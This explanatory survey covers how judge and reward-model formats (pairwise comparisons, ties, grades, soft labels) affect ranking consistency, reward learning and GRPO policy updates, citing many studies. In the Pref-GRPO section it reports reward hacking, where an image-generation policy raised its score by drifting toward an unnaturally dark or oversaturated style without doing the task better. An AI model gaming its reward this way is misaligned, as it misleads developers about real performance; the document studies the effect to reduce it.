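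Xu, Ruis and colleagues conclude that allowing ties increases non-transitivity, but the increase is clear only without the margin, where the judge's own ties presumably added semiorder patterns that could hardly occur before. With the margin, violations fell slightly under one prompt and rose slightly under the other. Since the counts don't separate true cycles from other violations, we can't tell from them whether the tie option creates or removes cycles. Yu and colleagues found a similar increase with a newer judge, Qwen2.5-Max, but their measure also mixes ties with cycles. No test from 2026 seems to change only the tie option and count true cycles separately.

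### What this does to a leaderboard

AlpacaEval compares every chatbot with one fixed opponent and ranks them by win rate. If the judge's preferences fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the choice of opponent wouldn't affect the ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 chatbots with one another and used each in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave the same position to 61% of the chatbots. Both measures are strict, because two close chatbots that swap places count as two changes.

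When the researchers averaged over both answer orders, the win rates contained no cycles but were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. If the rates were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. When the researchers used one randomly chosen judgment per question instead of the average, a cycle appeared among three of the chatbots.

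Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit to all the results. This raised the ranking's correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 85.4%. When both methods were corrected for answer length, the tournament raised the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%. The length correction alone had raised the original method's correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%, so the judge's preference for long answers distorted the ranking far more than the fixed opponent did.

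A round robin with 20 chatbots takes 190 pairings, whereas using one of them as a fixed opponent for the rest takes only 19. To reduce the number of pairings in a round robin, the researchers propose matching each new chatbot with a few opponents close to its current estimated strength. Adding a chatbot to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about five pairings, and the resulting rankings agreed with people's votes almost as well as rankings from a full round robin did.

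Inconsistent verdicts on close pairs may not harm a ranking much. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six language models compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. True cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge, while semiorder patterns made up between 3.6% and 29.3%.

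The least consistent judge, Gemma 3 4B, reversed its verdict on 78% of the pairs of school texts. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with people's, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which reversed only 22%. Gemma's better judgments on texts that were far apart made up for its inconsistency on close pairs. Across all 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on the pairs furthest apart strongly predicted ranking quality, but the overall rate of inconsistent triples did not reliably predict it. With only 12 results, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

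Close pairs matter more when a developer needs to find the best of several good answers, because a mistake there can change the winner.

### Removing cycles from training data

Developers sometimes train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, and the small judge may learn the larger one's contradictions. Yu and colleagues tried removing the contradictions before training. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare pairs of answers from 14 chatbots to AlpacaEval questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. They then looked for groups of answers in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every answer to every other.

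The study reports that 68% of Qwen2.5-Max's test answers were in such groups, but this doesn't mean 68% of triples were cycles. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers correctly but ties each one with its nearest neighbours. The chain of ties connects the worst answer to the best, so all seven count as inconsistent, even though the judge produced no cycle.

Within each group, the filter ranks the answers by their number of wins and discards any verdict that contradicts this ranking. It treats two answers with the same number of wins as tied, and if the original prompt didn't allow ties, it drops both verdicts on the pair. In total, it removed about 20% of the data.

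Yu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge on the full data and another on the filtered data. Filtering lowered the share of answers in inconsistent groups from 64.3% to 50.5%, averaged over five training sets. Removing a random 20% of verdicts instead had little effect, so it mattered which verdicts were removed. Filtering raised the judge's agreement with people only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

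The filter also treats all cycles alike, whatever their cause. It removes coin flips, but it also removes verdicts that reflect a real conflict between rigour and vividness, and replaces that conflict with a ranking by number of wins. *TrustJudge* (2025) instead uses the judge's probabilities to break ties. This reduces both cycles and semiorder patterns, but any method that breaks every tie would eliminate semiorder patterns, even if it broke ties at random.

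### Why ratings never form a cycle

A judge that rates each answer separately can't produce a cycle within one set of scores, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Turning those scores into comparisons preserves this order as long as each answer keeps one score and the higher score always wins. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the conversion might introduce new contradictions. That can happen if the judge scores the answers again for every comparison, or if the developer counts small gaps as ties, which can produce semiorder patterns, where A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

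This consistency comes from arithmetic and would hold for any scores. Even a judge that gave each answer a random score, or scored it by word count, would never produce a cycle. If a judge's preferences depend on conflicting criteria, the scores hide the conflict, because the judge has to combine the criteria into one number before anyone compares the answers.

In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's ratings could not form a cycle, but they tied on 67% of pairs, and GPT-5 found the better answer more often when it compared answers directly. A developer who picked the format with the fewest cycles would therefore have picked ratings.

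## How reward models learn from ties, grades and missing labels

In one example from Anthropic's public preference data, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, the other asks what kind of program they are looking for, and the first is labeled the winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) lists this pair among those that ten reward models scored almost equally on average. An annotator who could mark ties might have marked one here. The reward model learns different things from the pair depending on the label and how the developer turns it into a training loss.

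### What a forced label teaches about equal answers

Let d be the reward gap between two answers, rA − rB, and let σ(x) stand for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The standard loss, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry formula, is −ln σ(d) if A won and −ln σ(−d) if B won. If A wins a share w of the labels on pairs of this kind, the average loss is

L(d) = −w ln σ(d) − (1 − w) ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − w, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals w. That gives the gap the reward model learns:

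d = ln(w / (1 − w))

When judges split evenly between two equal answers, w is 0.5 and the reward gap is zero, which is correct. But if a style bias sends 70% of the labels to the more elaborate answer, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the bias is equally strong on other pairs, a plain answer whose reward should be 0.5 higher ends up 0.35 lower. Forcing a choice between equal answers is therefore harmless on average only if the judges' errors are unbiased.

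This calculation assumes many labels, but a typical pair has only one. With only one label, w is either 1 or 0, and the formula gives an infinite gap. The loss on a recorded win is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap normally stays finite because the reward model has to give similar answers similar scores, so opposite labels on similar pairs limit the gap. A flexible model that trains for long enough can memorise the labels. Random picks then produce large gaps in both directions, even though these gaps average out to zero.

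### Two formulas with room for a tie

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to judges who can't perceive small differences. Their judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. With λA = exp(rA) and λB = exp(rB) as the strengths of the two answers, the probabilities are

P(A wins) = λA / (λA + νλB)

P(B wins) = λB / (λB + νλA)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λAλB / ((λA + νλB)(λB + νλA))

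The threshold parameter ν is at least 1. When ν is 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If both answers have strength 1 and ν is 2, each wins with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and they tie with probability 3/(3 × 3) = 1/3.

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's to stay at λA/λB, as in the Bradley-Terry model, however many ties there were:

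P(A wins) = λA / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λAλB) / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λAλB))

The formula for the probability that B wins has λB as its numerator. ν can be zero or any positive number, and when ν = 0.5, two equally good answers tie a third of the time.

The two models predict different results when a developer discards ties. In this table, A is better by 1, and under both models equally good answers would have a one-in-three chance of a tie. The last two columns show the gap that a plain Bradley-Terry fit would estimate.

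| Judge follows | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap with ties dropped | Gap with ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 2 | 57.6% | 26.9% | 15.5% | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 50.7% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Dropping ties gives the right gap between two answers' scores if judges behave as Davidson assumed, but exaggerates it if they have a Rao-Kupper threshold. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that under Rao-Kupper, the remaining wins no longer follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Splitting ties evenly between the answers makes the gap too small in both cases. Neither method changes which answer is ahead.

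### Four ways to train on a tied pair

A developer can drop a tied pair, pick a winner at random, give the pair a soft label of 0.5 (half a win for each answer), or use a formula that includes ties. The table shows how each treatment affects two tied answers whose scores are currently 2 apart. "Force" means the slope of the loss, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry examples.

| Treatment | Effect on a gap of 2 |
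|---|---|
| Drop the pair | None |
| Random winner | Narrows it with a force of 0.88 or widens it with a force of 0.12 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | Narrows it with a force of 0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper tie, ν = 3 | Narrows it with a force of 0.67 |
| Davidson tie, ν = 1 | Narrows it with a force of 0.23 |

Picking a random winner for a tie also narrows the gap, with an average gradient of 0.38, so with unlimited data it would give the same result as a soft label. With limited data the soft label is better because it avoids the noise of a random choice. Both tie formulas also pull tied scores together, but with a larger or smaller gradient than the soft label. They change the effect of a recorded win too. Under Rao-Kupper with ν = 3, a win pushes two equal scores apart with a gradient of 0.75 instead of 0.5, since the winner must have cleared the threshold.

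Developers often drop pairs that have no clear winner. For Llama 3, Meta trained on pairs that judges had marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar answers. Dropping a pair makes sense when the judge abstained, but after a tie it discards the judgment that the two answers were about equally good.

When a pair has no label, the reward model still scores both answers. The gap between the scores depends on what the model learned from other pairs, so a missing label doesn't keep the scores close together.

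### What happens to ties left out of training

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured those gaps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It bases an answer's reward on how much more likely the policy is to write it than before training, then applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss to these rewards.

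For Chinese-to-English translation, the researchers had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The table shows results on new sentences, with the weakest of three settings for keeping the policy near its starting point.

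| Training data | Average gap on clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs | Ties recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 33% |
| Clear and tied pairs, all as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 | 62% |
| Clear and tied pairs, with Rao-Kupper ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 72% |

The average gap on tied pairs was below 1 in every row, even for the model that had seen only clear pairs. That model gave most tied pairs a win probability near 0 or near 1, but its large errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average.

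Recording ties as wins reduced the spread on tied pairs, but it reduced the gaps on clear pairs about as much. The spread on tied pairs was 1.6 times the average clear gap without ties in training, 2.0 times with ties recorded as wins, and 0.45 times with Rao-Kupper ties. Only the Rao-Kupper model, which has a formula for ties, learned to treat tied and clear pairs differently, but it recognised 75% of the clear pairs, while the model trained on clear pairs alone recognised 87%.

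The translations themselves didn't improve. Adding ties as wins made them worse, and did the same to summaries in a separate experiment. With either tie formula, the policy did about as well as with clear pairs alone but stayed closer to its starting point. It stayed closer because in DPO the gap between a pair's scores starts at zero, so a tied pair has no effect until training on other pairs moves its scores apart, and then it pulls them back together. This can be useful, since a policy that drifts far from its starting point may lose abilities it had before.

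An automatic score defined the ties in Chen and colleagues' study, and no person judged the pairs. The results favour modelling ties over forcing a choice or dropping them, but the researchers didn't test a soft label of 0.5, so the results can't show that the extra formula is needed.

### Random labels make real differences look smaller

Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out what a plain Bradley-Terry model learns if judges have a Rao-Kupper threshold, must name a winner anyway and pick at random when they would have declared a tie. If d is the true gap, the model learns

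d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²)exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the gap. With ν = 5, where two thirds of equal pairs would tie, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58 and a gap of 3 becomes 2.15, so smaller gaps shrink by a larger proportion. For very small gaps, the formula roughly multiplies the gap by 1 − T², where T is the share of equal pairs that judges would tie. Averaging a position-biased judge over both orders shrinks gaps by a factor of the same form. If judges would tie only a third of equal pairs, small gaps keep 89% of their size, so the effect is modest unless ties are common.

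The researchers then added a correction for this shrinkage to DPO. For a very small model with 160 million parameters, it raised agreement with the preferences in Anthropic's data from 53.3% to 60.4%. Two language-model judges also compared a larger model trained with the correction to one trained without it. Excluding ties, one judge picked the model trained with the correction in 55.8% of comparisons, and the other in 53.7%.

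The theory probably explains little of these gains. The formula shrinks gaps without reversing them, so undoing it shouldn't change which answer scores higher. The correction also trains the model toward a wider gap at each step, which may help a small model learn faster when it has seen the data only once.

In another experiment on the same data, Llama 3 70B found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs and Qwen2 72B found 3,553, which fits the earlier evidence that language-model judges rarely declare ties. The researchers trained one policy with Rao-Kupper ties and another with the original forced labels. The more ties the training data contained, the more often the tie-aware policy won against the other, and its win rate was clearly above 50% when every pair was a tie.

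That last result provides little evidence that learning from ties helps. If every pair is a tie, all the gaps start at zero and nothing moves them, so the tie-aware policy should hardly change. The comparison is then between a policy trained on forced labels and something close to the untrained starting model. It suggests that training on arbitrary winners made the policy worse, at least in the judges' view. Liu, Ge and Zhu acknowledge that they had no ties labelled by people.

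### Turning grades into soft labels

A soft label can also record how strongly a judge prefers an answer. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat a label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer answer A. A clear win for A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5, and "slightly better" as a value in between. They suggest telling judges what the words mean, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

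The method assumes that the labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer A, judges with a tie option could choose A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time. With a choice of A scored as 1 and a tie as 0.5, the average is still 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, finer labels have the same average as forced ones but less random noise.

To test this, the researchers used a large reward model to estimate the share for each pair, then produced labels in four formats. The table shows how often two small reward models trained on these labels chose the better answer on RewardBench, an older benchmark.

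| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact estimated share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option gave between two thirds and three quarters of the gain from knowing the exact share, and using five levels added little more. But the researchers generated the labels to satisfy their assumption. Real judges with a 70/30 style bias would violate it, and finer labels would reproduce that bias with less noise.

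Developers can also use grades as weights. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies the loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" counts several times as much as a "slightly better". A tie has a strength of zero and adds nothing to the loss. They chose this method because it had done better in earlier work than the plain loss and a version that requires a wider gap in reward for stronger preferences.

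When several people judge the same pair, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines their votes into one soft label, counting each tie as half a vote for each answer. Three votes for A, one for B and one tie give a label of 3.5/5, or 0.7. The method can't distinguish indifference from disagreement, because four ties and two votes for each answer both produce a label of 0.5.

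### Learning from grades or from their differences

If judges rated each answer separately, the developer can train the reward model to predict either the grades or only the differences between grades for the same prompt. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse when differences work better. They assume that each grade contains an offset that depends only on the prompt, for instance because a judge is more generous on easy questions. Subtracting one grade from another cancels this offset, as it does a judge's general leniency.

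This invented example has three answers to an easy prompt and three to a hard one.

| | Grades of short answers | Grades of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 5 | 4, 4 |
| Hard prompt | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Short answers get one point more than long ones on each prompt. But short and long answers have the same average grade overall, because most of the long answers belong to the easy prompt, where grades are higher. A model that predicts grades from length alone would therefore learn no effect of length, while a model trained on grade differences within each prompt would learn the full one-point effect.

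A real reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn part of the offset. When the developer chooses among a finite number of possible models, Lee, Kim and colleagues' error bound for training on grades includes a term for the part of the offset the model can't represent. That term doesn't shrink with more data, and it doesn't appear in their bound for training on differences.

For linear models, which add up weighted features of the prompt and answer, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the offset but can make the estimates noisier, depending on how much the features vary between answers to the same prompt. If the offset is small, training on the grades directly may work better. This helps explain why experiments disagree. On Atari games, for example, Christiano and colleagues found that neither comparisons nor direct scores were consistently better.

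The analysis covers squared errors rather than the Bradley-Terry loss, so its exact bounds don't carry over to most reward models. But it suggests a simple way to keep ties, which is to train on the difference between grades. If two answers both get a 4, the difference is zero, and the model learns from that zero as it would from any other value. Converting the grades into winners and losers would discard the pair.

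### Does a reward model need to predict ties?

Liu, Pan and colleagues object to the Rao-Kupper approach. They argue that a football forecast should include the chance of a draw, but a reward model only has to give useful scores. The tie formula adds a parameter to tune, and a five-level version would need more, while a soft label needs no such parameters.

Their own experiment on ties helps test this objection. They trained reward models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which had soft labels of 0.5. The loss in the table measures how well the predicted probabilities matched the estimated shares. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Accuracy is again measured on RewardBench.

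| Ties in training | Llama: loss | Llama: accuracy | Gemma: loss | Gemma: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

When trained without ties, both models usually chose the right answer, but the gaps between their scores were so large that they predicted the shares worse than a constant guess of 50% would have. Making ties a quarter of the training data largely fixed this and hardly changed accuracy. When trained only on ties, the models learned to give every answer the same score.

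Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that some ties improve reward learning. The evidence is strong for the size of the gaps but weak for accuracy, where most differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The evidence also supports their objection, because the soft labels corrected the gaps without any formula for ties. But their main experiments didn't include a model with Rao-Kupper ties, so they don't show which method corrects the gaps better.

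Later work has found that how ties are treated matters in some settings and not in others. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with labelling them 0.5 for models that learn how simple puzzle environments respond to actions. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties lowered the error of a baseline method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the RENEW method from 0.078 to 0.085. With five runs each, neither change is conclusive. A program identified the ties exactly by comparing each prediction with the true outcome. Ties from human judges are less reliable, so the results may not apply to them.

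In video generation, *Reward Lightning* (2026) handles ties with the Rao-Kupper model (ν = 5) because plain Bradley-Terry training often left sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos. A soft label might have solved the same problem.

A tie estimate is more useful when the data contain ties that nobody has marked. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that a recorded win is really a tie and weakens the training update accordingly. When the researchers replaced 30% of the pairs in a training set with pairs that had equal scores, PLC-DPO scored 68.5 and RE-PO, a competing method, scored 51.6. On real human judgments, however, PLC-DPO hardly detected ties. Its average tie probability was 8.1% for pairs on which the judges agreed and only 10.0% for pairs that most of them called a tie.

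The objection holds up fairly well. A reward model should learn from ties, because otherwise the gaps between its scores may become too large, but it seldom has to predict ties. The main exception is forced-choice data, where the developer has to infer which wins are really ties.

Developers can also create ties to reduce a style bias. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) starts from a winning answer and changes only attributes that shouldn't matter, so the pair is equal by construction. Suppose half the labels come from judges with the 70/30 bias and the other half are constructed ties with the same difference in style. The elaborate answer's share falls from 70% to 60%, and the learned gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. Constructed ties therefore don't remove the bias entirely unless they greatly outnumber the biased labels. Poorly selected ties can also push the reward model towards the opposite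 bias.

### Do equally good answers get similar scores?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a Ties section that tests reward models on 102 prompts with several equally valid answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so there are seven right answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score combines two checks. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best and worst right answers. These invented scores show how the two checks differ.

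| | Red | Green | Blue | Brown (wrong) | Spread of right answers | Gap to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Model Y | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Both models rank the right answers above brown, but only model X passes the check on gaps. Model Y fails because the gap between its scores for red and blue is much larger than the gap between its scores for blue and a wrong answer. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change either result, so a reward model can't pass just by making all its gaps small.

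The researchers trained their own reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on data in which every pair had a labeled winner. The table shows the Ties score, out of 100, of the best overall model for each combination of starting model and training data.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before preference training | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
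| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not reported | not reported | 88.3 |

Two of these models scored close to 90 with no ties in their training data, which further supports Liu, Pan and colleagues. The starting model and the mix of data made a large difference, so a developer can't assume that forced labels will work this well. The prompts are also easier than many real comparisons. Red and green are both plainly correct and brown is plainly wrong, whereas two long answers may differ in many small ways that a reward model could wrongly reward.

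The number of passes through the training data also affects the Ties score. For one starting model, making three passes instead of one raised the score from 51.7 to 58.2. With a learning rate about seven times as high, three passes lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1. Memorising arbitrary labels would explain the drop, but most of the reward model's other scores fell as well, so general overfitting would explain it equally well.

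Language-model judges have a different advantage on this test. The software makes them rate each answer separately because some prompts come with more than 20 answers, according to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms. Malik and colleagues found that these judges often give several answers the same rating. A judge that gave every right answer a 10 and every wrong one a 1 would get full marks. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7.

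Coarse ratings lower a judge's score in the other sections of the benchmark, where it has to find the one right answer among four and gets only half a point if two share the top rating. A high Ties score is therefore informative only alongside a high score on those sections. The best model overall, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, scored 81.2 on Ties, behind several models with lower averages.

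Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. The benchmark's average score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87, but the Ties score predicted them less well. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the tasks directly tested the skill that the Ties score measures. Whether red beats green by 0.2 or by 3 makes no difference when the developer keeps only the top answer.

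## What the format does to the reward given to the policy

In policy training, every answer's score affects the update, whereas a developer who only picks the best answer can ignore the gaps between the other scores. However, a common training method rescales the scores first, so a gap of 0.2 can have the same effect as a gap of 3.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, often eight, and a judge or reward model gives each one a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

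advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Subtracting the mean cancels the judge's leniency. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the normalized rewards unchanged. The judge's format then affects the update only through which answers tie and the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

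Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers. The last column shows what happens if the developer leaves out the division.

| Judge's output | Rewards | Advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal ratings | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One answer a point ahead | 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58 three times, +1.73 | −0.25 three times, +0.75 |
| One answer nine points ahead | 1, 1, 1, 10 | −0.58 three times, +1.73 | −2.25 three times, +6.75 |
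| Forced ranking, scored by win rate | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.50, +0.17, −0.17, −0.50 |

When all four answers tie, the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change, which is right if the answers are equally good. In the second row, the judge gave one answer an extra point, perhaps by chance, and that answer gets the same advantage as one that beats the others by nine points. The squares of the advantages add up to the number of answers unless every answer ties, so a group produces either a full update or none.

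A forced ranking never produces a full tie, so in the last row the judge had to put the four equal answers in some order. Each answer's reward is the share of the others it beat. Leaving out the division helps with ratings, because a one-point lead then counts one-ninth as much as a nine-point lead. It doesn't help with a forced ranking, which gives the same set of rewards whether the answers are equal or far apart in quality.

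When GRPO samples only two answers per prompt, any gap between their ratings gives advantages of +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore keeps only the sign of the gap, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. This turns the pair of ratings into a forced choice, unless the ratings are equal.

Ties waste samples, since the developer pays to generate and judge answers that don't change the policy. If a yes-or-no judge accepts 90% of answers, for example, it accepts all eight answers in about 43% of groups. A forced order uses every group, but when answers are equally good, it trains the policy on whatever decided the order, whether chance or a bias.

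### When small gaps become large advantages

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame the division for reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing the task better. They saw this when training an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. The policy made eight images per prompt, and a reward model scored each one separately. When the reward model was UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. When it was HPSv2, the scores also kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated around step 160.

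Their explanation is that images made for the same prompt look alike and get nearly the same score. The standard deviation of those scores is then tiny, and dividing by it turns small gaps into large advantages, which they call an "illusory advantage". HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and training on HPSv2's scores failed sooner. That fits the explanation, but two reward models are weak evidence for a general pattern.

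A group with tiny gaps between ratings gets as large an update as a group with big gaps, but no larger, because the standard deviation shrinks with the gaps and the two changes cancel. The ratings 7, 7, 7, 8 and 1, 1, 1, 10 show this. The paper's derivation, in which the update grows in proportion to 1 divided by the standard deviation, makes the effect look stronger than it is. Equally large updates are still harmful if the tiny gaps come from noise or bias.

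The proposed remedy is to have a second model compare every pair of images and use each image's win rate as its reward. Wang, Li and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effect of win rates from the effect of a different judge. The control kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates, counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. The table shows how well the trained models followed prompts on two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the first, UniGenBench, which the researchers built themselves.

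| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

On UniGenBench, direct comparisons beat the scores by 5.84 points. Only 0.70 points of that gain appeared in the control, which changed the form of the reward, and the other 5.14 came with the new judge. The researchers still conclude that relative comparisons stabilise training, because the control also produced much less of the dark style. Win rates seem to have reduced the hacking, while the better judge did most to improve how well the images followed the prompts.

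The method tolerated some noise in the comparisons. Flipping 10% of the results at random lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92, which was still well above the result of training on scores. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

### Why win rates helped

These results are puzzling at first, because a forced ranking also turns tiny gaps into large advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the larger variance of win rates. Variance alone can't explain it, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation in both cases, so every group without a full tie ends up with the same spread.

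Win rates do change how that spread is distributed. Suppose four similar images get scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.10, and the last scores highest because it is the darkest.

| Reward | Advantages | Dark image's lead over the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | −0.82, −0.57, −0.32, +1.70 | 2.02 |
| Win rates from the scores | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0.89 |

With scores, the dark image is an outlier and gets most of the credit. With win rates, it gets the same credit whether it is much darker than the others or only slightly darker. In a group of eight, a single outlier can have an advantage of 2.65 with scores, while the top image in a strict ranking gets only 1.53. This would explain why the control reduced the dark style. Using win rates wouldn't remove the bias, because the dark image still wins its comparisons.

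The rest of the improvement probably depends on the judge that compares the images. It may detect real differences that separate scores miss, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's experiment. It may also choose more randomly between near-identical images, where a biased reward model would favour the darker one every time. Random choices cancel out over many prompts, so they do less harm than a small but constant bias. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, win rates from a judge with a strong style bias could make the results worse.

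### How far the division can inflate a gap

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, work out a limit for rewards that are either 0 or 1. They train language models to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit threads in which several people answered the same request. The policy writes eight lists of titles for each request. The title at each position in a list earns a reward if someone in the thread recommended it.

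With 0/1 rewards and eight lists, the standard deviation is smallest when one list differs from the other seven (0.33) and largest when they split four to four (0.5). Dividing by it therefore stretches the gaps in one group of lists at most 1.51 times as much as in another. This limit doesn't hold when rewards are fractions. Suppose a list's reward is the share of people in the thread who named its title. If one of 40 people named the title on one list and nobody named the titles on the others, that list gets 0.025 and the others get 0. After the division its advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named its title, so GRPO gives one person's vote the weight of 40.

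GRPO rescales a judge's ratings in the same way, so on a scale from 0 to 100, a lead of one point can count as much as a lead of 100. An accept-or-reject format avoids this because its scores can't differ by a small amount. Averaging several grades, or weighting grades by their probability, breaks ties but creates even smaller gaps, and GRPO gives these full weight even if they don't reflect a real difference between the responses.

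Li and colleagues describe the 40-fold case as the worst case and don't expect it to be typical. In one of their runs, training with averaged rewards broke down after about 850 steps. In tests on another model, when they also controlled the length of the lists, averaged rewards did about as well as 0/1 rewards.

Li and colleagues' own method reduces ties without a finer scale. The earlier approach picked one person from the thread at random and rewarded only the titles that person had named. In 55% of the comparisons on the film data, all eight lists then got the same reward. The new method instead rewarded any title that anyone in the thread had named, and full ties fell to 12%. Training needed 25% to 53% as many steps to match the accuracy that the earlier approach reached after 2,000 steps. Fewer ties can't explain all of this speedup, because the new reward also no longer depended on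 which person the computer picked.

### When the reward depends on the other answers

Unlike a rating, a win rate depends on which other answers the policy wrote. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which normally just reduces noise. Gao and colleagues prove that this subtraction can change what the policy learns if one answer affects the rewards of the others. GRPO then favours answers that lower the others' rewards, as well as answers that earn a high reward themselves.

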